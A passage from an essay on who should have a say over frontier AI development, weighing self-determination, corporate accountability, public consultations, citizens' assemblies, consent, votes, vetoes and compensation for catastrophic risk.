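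China has had to give up little for its openness to oversight so far, because the United States has refused oversight and nobody has tested China's position. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US–China agreement on AI incidents, which suggests that the two governments can bargain when they want to. As long as the United States rejects oversight in principle, it cannot tell outsiders that Chinese refusal alone leaves it no choice.

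A good answer about rivals might show that everyone is safest if the United States continues, but it would not show that Americans alone should judge whether that is true. The nurse could accept the reasoning and still want someone independent to check the odds.

### When a few powers set the limits

Outside control can also be unjust. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop other countries from building the most capable systems, and enforced the ban with export controls or force. There is a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five nuclear powers and required its other members to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, those members got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

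A monopoly on very advanced AI could be worse than one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are mainly a means of destruction, while advanced AI could also produce medicines, machines and scientific discoveries. Countries outside the monopoly would bear the risk of its failure and depend on its owners for the benefits, perhaps permanently.

Song has a related worry that a dominant power could use a world state to extend its reach and call its use of force policing. Leading powers that controlled an international AI agency could use it the same way.

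Several governments raised this concern at the UN in September. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Tinubu's statement, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said government control over innovation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create".

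Milei's objection applies to developers as well as regulators, since both hold power over other people. The concern about gatekeeping is stronger, because a safety limit could easily be unfair even if the same rule applied to every state. If governments froze capabilities at the level of December 2026, American and Chinese companies would keep the models they have, and everyone else would stay behind.

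Countries without frontier developers have a strong claim to the AI they need for hospitals, schools and farms, since their use of it endangers few people abroad. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported a proposed fund to build up such capacity, and South Korea proposed a global hub so that no country would be excluded from AI's basic benefits. That claim does not extend to a training run that could kill everyone. India and the United States have equally little right to impose that danger on each other. If the United States continues such runs while preventing India from starting one, Indians can legitimately object to the inequality, even if the ban makes them safer.

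This is an argument for limits that also bind the powers proposing them, and that other countries help to write. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for this when she said a technology that will affect every state needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in making the rules. Mottley's reasoning applies the all-affected principle to states instead of individuals. This supports a country's claim to a say while respecting self-determination, but it also gives a voice to governments that do not represent their people.

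Support for international rules on AI is wider than the US position might suggest, though far from universal. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before deployment, common standards and work towards an international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. The United States did not join (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

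### Is the nation deciding?

The self-determination defence also assumes that a people or its government makes the decision. But Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned at the General Assembly of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals.

A people can choose to leave important matters to others. Stilz allows that a self-determining people might even choose a monarch, if his decisions reflect its shared commitments and it can change the arrangement. Americans could still take control of frontier AI through legislation in Congress. But until Congress acts, the choices of a few executives are hard to describe as the will of the American people, and a foreigner who objects to those choices is not overriding anything Americans have decided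 together.

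## Do private companies owe outsiders a say?

Fung and Gray begin their discussion of the all-affected principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire who calls himself T. R. McHooligan sets out to cool the planet on his own. From a base in Texas he fires sulphur into the atmosphere, where it reflects some of the sun's radiation back into space. Some countries get milder weather or escape the rising sea, while others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask who besides McHooligan should have a say.

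In the novel, Texas is too libertarian to interfere with McHooligan's project, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice it. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers in the name of "climate peacekeeping", because they have no democratic means of protecting their people. McHooligan is a private citizen with a project of his own, and the founders of an AI company could describe themselves the same way. If only governments owe people a say, a nurse in Nairobi endangered by an American company's training run has a complaint against the US government but not against the company.

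### Outsiders' claims against the firm

The philosopher Carol Gould thinks companies can owe outsiders a say directly. In her chapter of *Taming Economic Power* (Fung and Gray, 2024), she gives two grounds for a say in how a firm is run. The first is that people who work together towards shared goals should have equal rights to steer what they do, so employees should ideally choose their managers. The second is that outsiders have a right to "democratic input" into a decision that could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. Depending on the case, that could mean a hearing, representation or, where outsiders have more to lose than the decision-makers, full participation.

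Gould argues that companies are partly public, despite being private property, because they operate under charters and property laws that public authorities create. She also thinks it is too weak to ask managers only to consider everyone with a stake in the firm, as much of business ethics does. Managers should hear from the distant people their decisions will affect, not just imagine the effects on them.

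The nurse easily passes this test, since few rights are more basic than the right to life. How much say she would get is less clear. An engineer at the company would die in the same catastrophe, so by that measure she has no more to lose than he does and does not meet the condition for full participation. But the engineer also earns a salary from the project and may own shares in it, whereas she may bear only the danger. Letting employees run the company would not solve this, because they might want the training run to go ahead to protect their jobs. Gould accepts that worker-controlled firms would also have to consider their effects on outsiders.

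In *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, Stehr (2022) applies the principles of democratic inclusion to business corporations. If a say is owed to those subject to a company's rules, workers have the strongest claim, because an employment contract gives the employer wide room to give orders, while a sales contract entitles the company only to payment. Stehr thinks the all-affected principle suits corporations better, but it produces a very large electorate. Applied consistently, it would even be a reason to replace markets with democratic planning, since almost everything a large company makes or sells affects somebody outside it.

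Many people would take that as a reason to reject the principle. Gould's narrower test avoids the problem, because it would let the nurse object to the training run but leave the company to set its own prices.

Terry Macdonald, a political theorist writing in the same collection, agrees that the all-affected principle covers corporations but doubts that a say within one is always worth having. Macdonald thinks people need access to whichever institutions can advance their interests, which may not be the ones that harmed them. Companies often consult local communities to little effect beyond good publicity, because they are not equipped to serve most of those communities' interests. If a company wants to pollute less but lacks the expertise, people nearby may do better through a body that also includes governments and charities. If it does not want to pollute less, they may do better by helping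 to build a regulator that can pressure it.

By this standard, a place inside an AI company would help the nurse more on some questions than on others. Nobody at the company wants to cause a catastrophe, so she would have allies there if she asked for better testing or tighter security. Her interests and the company's are more likely to diverge over speed, because the company gains by reaching a new capability before its rivals. She would probably need an outside institution to get the company to stop.

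### Is obeying the law enough?

Companies can reply that they owe outsiders only obedience to legitimate law. Citizens who want safer AI can elect governments that will require it. On this view, a company that invites the public to set its policies is taking over part of the state's job.

Erman and Furendal (2024) give part of the case for this view in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. Nobody has authorised technology companies to decide for other people, and when companies help write regulation they represent only themselves. Erman and Furendal contrast them with "democratic agents", which get their authority from an election, as the European Parliament does, or from a body that voters have authorised. Private organisations can acquire such authority through delegation, as the International Committee of the Red Cross did when the Geneva Conventions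 gave it a mandate to monitor compliance with humanitarian law. But states usually delegate to civil society organisations, and Erman and Furendal think companies' prospects of gaining authority this way are bleak.

They allow that companies could become "agents of democracy" by strengthening values such as transparency and accountability in their own decisions. But a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would still lack the authority to decide on citizens' behalf.

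Companies may have obligations beyond obeying the law, and Erman and Furendal do not deny this. They say that democratic AI governance requires the people AI affects to choose its goals collectively. Their later essay, *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the premise that AI affects everyone and that its development should therefore arguably be under democratic control.

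Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He gives five objections: the call does not answer a real demand for legitimation, participation overlaps with existing governance, it uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, it creates moral oversights, and it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

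These objections are stronger against public votes on every hospital's scheduling software than against a say over frontier training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that regulators could concentrate on five to ten large companies, each capable of a frontier training run only once or twice a year. At most about 20 decisions a year would then need public deliberation, which is few enough to be affordable. The objection about overlap applies to Americans, who already have Congress, but not to the nurse, who has no representative whose work a new body would duplicate.

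Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider plausible at first. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that participation matters even if it does not improve the result, because developers can treat the people they affect as equals only by listening to them. They cite a 2019 experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect.

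Wielinga and Buijsman accept that participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best one. The experiment is also a reason to be wary of corporate consultations, because if people feel more fairly treated after a discussion that changes nothing, a company can gain public trust without giving up any power.

### When regulators serve only their own citizens

Fung and Gray also consider a version of the story in which the United States is well governed and its people back McHooligan because they expect to gain from his project. He would then be obeying the laws of a legitimate democracy. The countries with worse storms would still have no say, and they could no longer complain that nobody was regulating him.

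A company could be in the same position with a training run. In the earlier example, a one per cent risk of extinction costs each person 0.4 expected life-years. Suppose the run also gives each of the country's 340 million residents benefits worth 0.5 life-years. A conscientious regulator that counted only residents would find a net gain of 34 million life-years and approve the run. The 7.86 billion people elsewhere would lose about 3.1 billion. The company would have a valid licence from an elected government, but nobody would have consulted the people who bore almost all of the loss.

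So a company can answer an American critic by pointing to American law, because the critic helps choose the people who make it, but it can't give the nurse that answer because she has no part in choosing them. The company might reply, with some justification, that her quarrel is with the American government, which ought to have taken her into account. But the company is the one endangering her, and it can choose not to take advantage of a gap in the law. Companies also influence the law. Anthropic sent Congress its own draft bill, and Erman and Furendal note that OpenAI lobbied lawmakers during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A company that relies on the law to justify its conduct should not also press for weaker law.

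However, the point about authority limits what the company can do for the nurse. If the company polled the whole world and followed the result, it would have listened to her, but it would still have chosen the questions and decided how to count the answers. It could more plausibly promise to give outsiders the information they need, hear their objections and accept the decisions of a body that someone else convenes.

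Another possibility is to take the most dangerous work out of companies' hands. Belfield proposes that companies, the US government and its allies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs, and suggests that it could be more legitimate than projects led by technology companies or by one state. The partnership would give allied governments a share in the decisions, but people in countries outside the alliance would have about as much say as before.

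### What company leaders say about their right to decide

Leaders of AI companies often say that they should not decide alone. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted everyone on earth to have "a really thoughtful deliberative conversation about where we want to draw the boundary" (quoted by Hélène Landemore and Rich Wilson in *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, Democracy Without Borders). The same year, Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of Superintelligence*, which suggested a global institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A campaign letter, *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023), credits Altman with proposing a worldwide equivalent of the convention that drafted the US Constitution.

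In July 2025 an advisory board that OpenAI had set up called AI "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and recommended that a non-profit keep control of the company (AP News, *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*, 2025). That would restrain the profit motive, but a non-profit's board is also a private body, and the public does not choose its members.

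Amodei has suggested that democratic institutions might help shape the documents that set out how AI models should behave. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) reports that he doubted whether today's legislatures could manage such a technical and weighty task. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt more openly favours leaving matters to industry. Landemore and Wilson quote him as saying that he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries".

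Schmidt's position is at least consistent with what the companies do. Altman's statement is more generous, since "every person on earth" includes the nurse, but it did not commit OpenAI to wait for the conversation or to respect its result. Amodei may be right to doubt legislatures, but if they are not capable enough and companies have no mandate, somebody has to create another body. Until then the companies will keep deciding, as Anthropic did when it delayed its pretraining.

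### What the companies asked the public

Companies have consulted the public, sometimes on a large scale. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), by Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, describes one exercise by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. Anthropic ran the first of its two with the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to help govern technology.

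| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI, 2023) | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototype methods for gathering public views on the use of AI | OpenAI made no promise to act on the results, and Landemore says the programme never approached what the company's reach could support |
| Public constitution (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model to follow | Anthropic refined a model on the principles, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model |
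| Interviews by an AI interviewer (Anthropic, 2025) | Nearly 81,000 users of Claude, its AI model, in 159 countries and 70 languages | How people use AI and what they hope to use it for, among other questions | Landemore mentions no decision that the interviews changed |

OpenAI paid people to invent methods of consultation, which is different from consulting the public about its own decisions. Its call for proposals said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* concludes that OpenAI understood democracy more as a thin patina of legitimacy than as making authoritative decisions. That is harsh on a pilot programme, since nobody should bind a company to untested methods. But OpenAI has had three years to move beyond the pilot, and Landemore is still asking Altman to finish what he started.

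Anthropic's public constitution, a document setting out the values and rules a model should follow, came closest to giving people influence, because their principles went into the training of a model. One Project's *How to Make AI*, a campaign group's proposal for public control of AI, goes further and credits the Collective Intelligence Project's assemblies with shaping guidelines at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with contributions from Claude and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic did not invite the public to contribute to this version as it had in 2023, so the public's influence depended on the company's choice.

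Who took part also matters. The 2023 exercise recruited only Americans. The interviews covered far more countries but included only people who already used Claude. The nurse, who has never used an AI model, could not have taken part in either, and interviewing more users would not have changed that.

Landemore's account doesn't suggest that people in any of the three exercises were asked how much catastrophic risk they would accept, though she describes the questions only in part, so one of them may have touched on it. The exercises mainly covered methods of consultation, a model's principles and people's own uses of AI. Someone can tell an interviewer that she hopes AI will help her children learn without saying whether she would accept a one per cent chance of extinction in exchange. To find out, a company would have to give people its own estimate of the danger, explain how uncertain the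 estimate was, and ask whether it should go ahead.

Landemore wants the companies to go much further and use their chatbots for a worldwide consultation, since no government has direct contact with so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. Landemore acknowledges that the participants might not be representative and that AI models are not neutral summarisers. The Economist compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent. To correct for these problems, Landemore would follow the consultation with slower deliberation between people, and would have the UN make sure that the companies did not end up owning the process.

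That safeguard is essential if the subject is risk. A company that asked a billion customers whether to continue would be asking through a product it profits from, and its wording of the question and summary of the danger could easily determine the answer.

### Seats for the public inside the company

A company could give the public a permanent place in its governance instead of consulting it from time to time. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI* (2023), argue that the board gave way so easily because it lacked legitimacy. They also find it alarming that four board members who barely explained themselves had such control over so powerful a company. They propose replacing or supplementing the appointed members with a citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot from all over the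 world.

An assembly of 150 people chosen in proportion to the world's population would include about six Americans and one Kenyan. Its members would have a say in decisions before the company made them, which no consultation has offered. They would have no shares to protect and would have to explain their decisions to the public.

It is less certain that an assembly would have held out where OpenAI's board did not. The board already had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but a company cannot operate without its staff and investors, and they could refuse to accept an assembly's decision too. The public might side more readily with an assembly than with four directors if people knew about the assembly and trusted it. A company that created an assembly voluntarily could also abolish it, unless a law or a binding charter prevented this.

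An assembly would also control only one company. Its members might face the same choice as Amodei, between continuing and leaving the field to less careful rivals, and might reasonably decide to continue. Even so, people who do not profit from the decision would have examined the odds. They would need independent experts, because an assembly that learned about the danger only from the company would tend to reach the company's conclusions.

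Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, a body outside the companies that could influence all of them. Its 100 members would be chosen at random from across the United States. After three months of training, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. The government would require the models it buys to follow one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

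Frazier's scheme has a sanction, which none of the consultations had. It also avoids the weaknesses of two earlier corporate experiments. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but too few took part. Its parent company, Meta, later created an Oversight Board of lawyers, former policymakers and civil society figures to review its decisions about users' posts, but users had no direct connection with it. Frazier's council would be chosen by lot, so it would not depend on turnout and would include ordinary people.

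But the companies could write some of the drafts, and industry experts would help prepare the training. A constitution can require a finished model to refuse to help build a biological weapon, but it does not settle whether a company should start a training run, how well it must protect the model's weights or how long it should wait. Every council member would also come from the United States. The US government could keep Frazier's sanction and let a global assembly choose the constitutions, but an administration that rejects global governance of AI is very unlikely to try this.

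## What would a say consist of: consultation, a vote, a veto or compensation?

A seat on a council like Frazier's would give a person a vote on a document. Many critics of AI companies make a demand that sounds much stronger, that nobody should build the most powerful systems without humanity's consent. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, complains that about six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls this a form of tyranny.

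The critics rarely spell out what would count as consent from so many people. The people who endanger a nurse in Nairobi might owe her a hearing, one vote among billions, a veto over the project, or payment for the risk.

### What the campaigners ask for

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, attributes to several researchers the view that building superintelligence without explicit, humanity-wide consent is an impermissible imposition. One of them is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Aguirre's own wording is looser. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that such a large and irreversible choice ought to be "made deliberately by humanity as a whole". He calls it deeply wrong that nearly all of humanity has no part in the discussion, and urges the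 groups AI will affect to demand inclusion. In his closing chapter, he leaves open the option of going further after strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue".

This is a demand for participation that does not require everyone to agree, and Aguirre does not say who would decide if the dialogue ended in disagreement. He asks for less agreement on stopping. The United States and China would each decide not to build superintelligence, then make an agreement with other countries. A defender could say that stopping needs less agreement because people can reverse it later, while creating a superintelligence may be irreversible.

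Rost also names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, quoted on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. In *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast, Soares argues for an international ban on research towards it. But in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page on their book's website, the two say that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after greatly improving its understanding. If they are right about the danger, consent matters less than it seems, because a unanimous vote would not make superintelligence any safer.

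The best-known version of the demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its signatories, called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. But the text sets two conditions, so the public could refuse even a system that scientists agreed was safe.

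The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a reason for wanting the second condition in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He argues that even if the companies' plans succeed without a catastrophe, they are likely to cause havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society. People might reasonably object to those changes.

Three different things can be treated as consent in this debate. Individual consent is the kind a surgeon needs from a patient, who can refuse. Collective authorisation is a decision by a body entitled to act for a group, such as a parliament ratifying a treaty, and it binds the members who voted against it. Majority support means only that most people favour something, which a poll can measure without any decision having been made. Harris's complaint about eight billion people sounds like a demand for individual consent, and Aguirre's "humanity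 as a whole" sounds like collective authorisation. Majority support might be enough for "public buy-in".

### If anyone could refuse

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a one per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers say no, and he waits. Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

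The people in a car are few enough for each to have a veto. If one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people refused, there would be about 8,200 refusals. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,600. So requiring everyone's consent would almost certainly block any activity that puts everyone at risk, whatever its benefits and however small the risk.

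Giving everyone a veto would forbid ordinary technologies too, including driving and flying. Häggström accepts that it would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would stop the technological progress behind today's wealth. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it wrong to call anything weaker "informed consent", because individuals could not opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit engineering on this scale, and that AI companies need the collective, democratic consent of the population instead.

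One could exempt very small risks from the rule. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, far less than the risk of crossing a street. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths, and he is unsure whether that alone makes a project wrong, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can give absurd results. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in return for AI's help against other dangers. Thoughtful people could therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of thousands, and they would still have to settle who decides.

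There are better reasons to treat driving and extinction differently. Most pedestrians also travel by road, or eat food that came by lorry, so they share in the benefits of the traffic that endangers them. They can vote for lower speed limits. And a country that sets its limits too high can count the deaths and lower the limits, which nobody could do after an extinction. These reasons support a strong collective check on frontier AI, but not a veto for every individual.

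Blocking AI also imposes losses on people who have not agreed to them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, about 745 million people would die during the delay, at the daily death rate Bostrom uses. Any of them whom faster progress would have saved could also object that they had no say.

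Aguirre admits that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He replies that people can wait until development is safe, and that almost everyone will still get the rewards. That is true of humanity as a whole, but much less true of someone who is 75 or fatally ill now.

If both going ahead and holding back required everyone's consent, neither would be permissible. A believer in strict consent must therefore say that one of them does not need it. The usual answer is that a company starting a dangerous training run threatens people's lives, while a government forbidding it leaves people with illnesses the government did not cause. Patients have a strong claim to treatment, but not to treatment that endangers everyone else without their agreement. This seems right if the risk of extinction is one per cent. It is less persuasive if the risk is one in a billion, because the government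 would then be withholding a likely cure to prevent something that would almost certainly never happen.

### Votes and polls

A vote gives everyone an equal part in a decision without letting any one person stop it. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and he says there are none at present. The Daily Maverick columnist also calls for a public vote, but admits to having no idea what the ballot question would be.

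The wording of a ballot question matters a great deal. Voters could answer "Should companies build superintelligence?" differently from "Should companies build superintelligence once scientists agree that it is safe?" A vote on a single training run would be clearer, but most voters would need help to understand what was special about that run.

So far campaigners have relied on polls. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its Statement, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

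The institute's leaders overstated what these figures show. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure. Aguirre said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, adding "We did", but the institute had asked only Americans. The 64 per cent had also given a conditional answer, and some of them might support superintelligence if scientists reached agreement.

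Truthdig goes further, predicting that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise. It cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent felt more excited than concerned. But someone can worry about AI without wanting to abolish it. Signatures are even weaker evidence of what the public wants, because only supporters sign. The Future of Life Institute lists about 134,000 signatures on its Statement, or roughly one for every 61,000 people on Earth.

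The Statement's phrase "strong public buy-in" leaves open which public it means and how strong its support must be. A majority of Americans could meet that condition without anyone having asked the nurse. If it required the support of two-thirds of the world's people, just over a third of them, about 2.7 billion, could together block development. A higher threshold would let a smaller minority block it, making the vote more like a veto.

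The default when neither side wins a majority matters as much as the threshold. Suppose that 45 per cent of voters favour a training run, 35 per cent oppose it and the rest are undecided. The run goes ahead if opponents need a majority to stop it, but not if supporters need a majority to start it. The Statement would put the burden on supporters, because the prohibition would stay until they had won the public over. At present the burden falls on opponents, since developers can proceed unless a legislature acts.

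Even a fair vote leaves the minority at risk, since a majority could still approve a reckless training run. Giving more weight to the votes of people with more to lose might help them, but it creates other problems.

Powerful people can also deprive others of a meaningful vote, most simply by never holding one. Truthdig quotes Altman telling the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI did not set up these elections, and its board still consists mainly of executives and former executives.

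A single approval could also be stretched over many decisions. Häggström points out that somebody who accepts a 2 per cent risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and for rival companies' models too. At 2 per cent each, humanity's chance of surviving 35 such releases is slightly less than half. Voters who approved the first release would not have agreed to that combined risk.

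The hardest problem with a vote is that voters might be unable to reverse their decision. Rost notes that legislatures can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor those bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. People who authorised a system far more capable than themselves might be unable to do any of this. Parliaments often make decisions that are hard to undo, but a later parliament can usually repeal a law. A vote to build an uncontrollable superintelligence could be the last vote that mattered, so it needs stronger support than an ordinary one.

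### Being informed and heard

In a consultation, decision-makers must tell people what they plan, listen to objections and take them into account, but they still make the decision. Of the four forms, consultation is the easiest to extend to foreigners, since it needs no worldwide electoral roll.

Consultation can also improve the decision. An epidemiologist in Nairobi may know how quickly an engineered disease would overwhelm Kenyan hospitals, which a safety team in San Francisco may not have considered. And decision-makers find it harder to ignore inconvenient objections when they have to answer them in public.

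People cannot object to a risk that nobody has told them about. In 1945 some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, though their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but, as Häggström stresses, the people in charge did not know that then. The project was secret, so almost nobody else could have asked them to wait for that work.

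Häggström finds a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report said that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed to characterise these risks fully. OpenAI was far more open than the Manhattan Project, because anyone could read the warning. But it published the report with the model, so readers learned of the uncertainty only after OpenAI had decided to release GPT-4.

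A company can make a hearing meaningless by holding it too late, asking about something else, or changing nothing in response. The consultations that OpenAI and Anthropic have held so far were mostly about how models should behave, and the companies were free to ignore the answers. A meaningful hearing on a training run would have to take place before the run began, include the company's own estimate of the danger, and end with a public reply to the main objections. Anthropic's current delay would allow time for this.

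Even after a good hearing, the nurse depends on the company's goodwill. She can show that its reasoning is poor, but the company can start the run anyway if it disagrees.

### The balloon that never flew

Häggström suggests that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, may be the closest analogy to releasing superhuman AI, because it too could affect almost everyone. In one small geoengineering project, a hearing turned into a power to block.

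Researchers at Harvard designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A balloon would rise to about 20 kilometres, release up to two kilograms of a mineral dust such as calcium carbonate, and fly back through the plume to measure it. The team planned a first flight in June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. That flight would have tested only the equipment, without releasing any particles.

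Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter asking Harvard's advisory committee to stop the project. They said the technology could have catastrophic consequences and the researchers had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or the Swedish public. At the end of March the committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

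The Saami Council had no legal veto over the flight. It had influence because Harvard had appointed a committee that could advise against a launch, and the state-owned company due to launch the balloon had reason to care about Swedish opinion. A frontier developer does not depend on the nurse's goodwill in this way, so a letter from Nairobi would probably achieve much less.

The case also shows why people disagree about vetoes. Supporters of the research could correctly say that the council had stopped a harmless equipment test. The council objected to where the research might lead, and the best time to raise that objection is early, before a technology has money and powerful users behind it. The same dispute would arise over AI if a country blocked a small, safe experiment because it was a step towards superintelligence.

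A local veto gives a few people great influence over a global question. The Saami happened to live where the SCoPEx researchers wanted to launch, but the eventual effects could have reached everyone. A farmer in a hot country who might one day benefit from a cooler climate had no part in the decision. A local veto is also easy to avoid by going elsewhere. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the government, which announced a ban only afterwards.

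A veto for every state would close the gap, but it would come close to a total ban. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing a proposed training run, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 20,000. A government might also refuse in order to win aid or a trade deal. Its veto would then be mainly a way to get compensation, which might never reach the nurse.

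Aguirre proposes a more limited power to block, through legislation that would let a judge grant injunctive relief, halting AI training that is clearly dangerous to the public. Unlike a veto, this would require the objector to show good evidence of danger, so one person's unreasonable fear could not stop everything. Aguirre does not say whether foreigners could apply. If they could, the nurse would have a real check on the company, though she would need to pay for lawyers and persuade an American judge.

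### Paying people to bear a risk

People who have no say may be owed compensation instead. Compensation is not strictly a form of say, because a company can pay somebody without letting her influence anything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers acts that might violate another person's rights but probably will not. A society could forbid them, allow them if the agent compensates the people he actually injures, or allow them if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Nozick thinks some risky acts may go ahead with compensation, because asking everyone beforehand would often be impossible or far too expensive.

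He does not think people may generally harm others as long as they pay. If anybody could attack others and pay afterwards, people would live in fear. A payment that only just makes up for the harm also leaves the whole profit with the person who caused it, whereas someone who can refuse a deal can bargain for a share.

Compensating only the people who are injured works for many accidents and encourages companies to take care. Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems, meaning that developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. After human extinction, however, nobody would be left to claim, order or pay compensation. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors with claims, but the damages would far exceed any company's assets. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, liability gives it no further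 reason to avoid an even larger one. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and calls for licences and regulators as well.

The remaining option is to pay everybody in advance. Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $1 million. American regulators use higher figures, and the Environmental Protection Agency recommends $7.4 million in 2006 prices.

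The table multiplies these values by the chance that a training run kills everyone, for a population of 8.2 billion.

| Chance of extinction | Value of a statistical life | Payment to each person | Worldwide total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $10,000 | $82 trillion |
| 1% | $7.4 million | $74,000 | $607 trillion |
| One in a million | $1 million | $1 | $8.2 billion |

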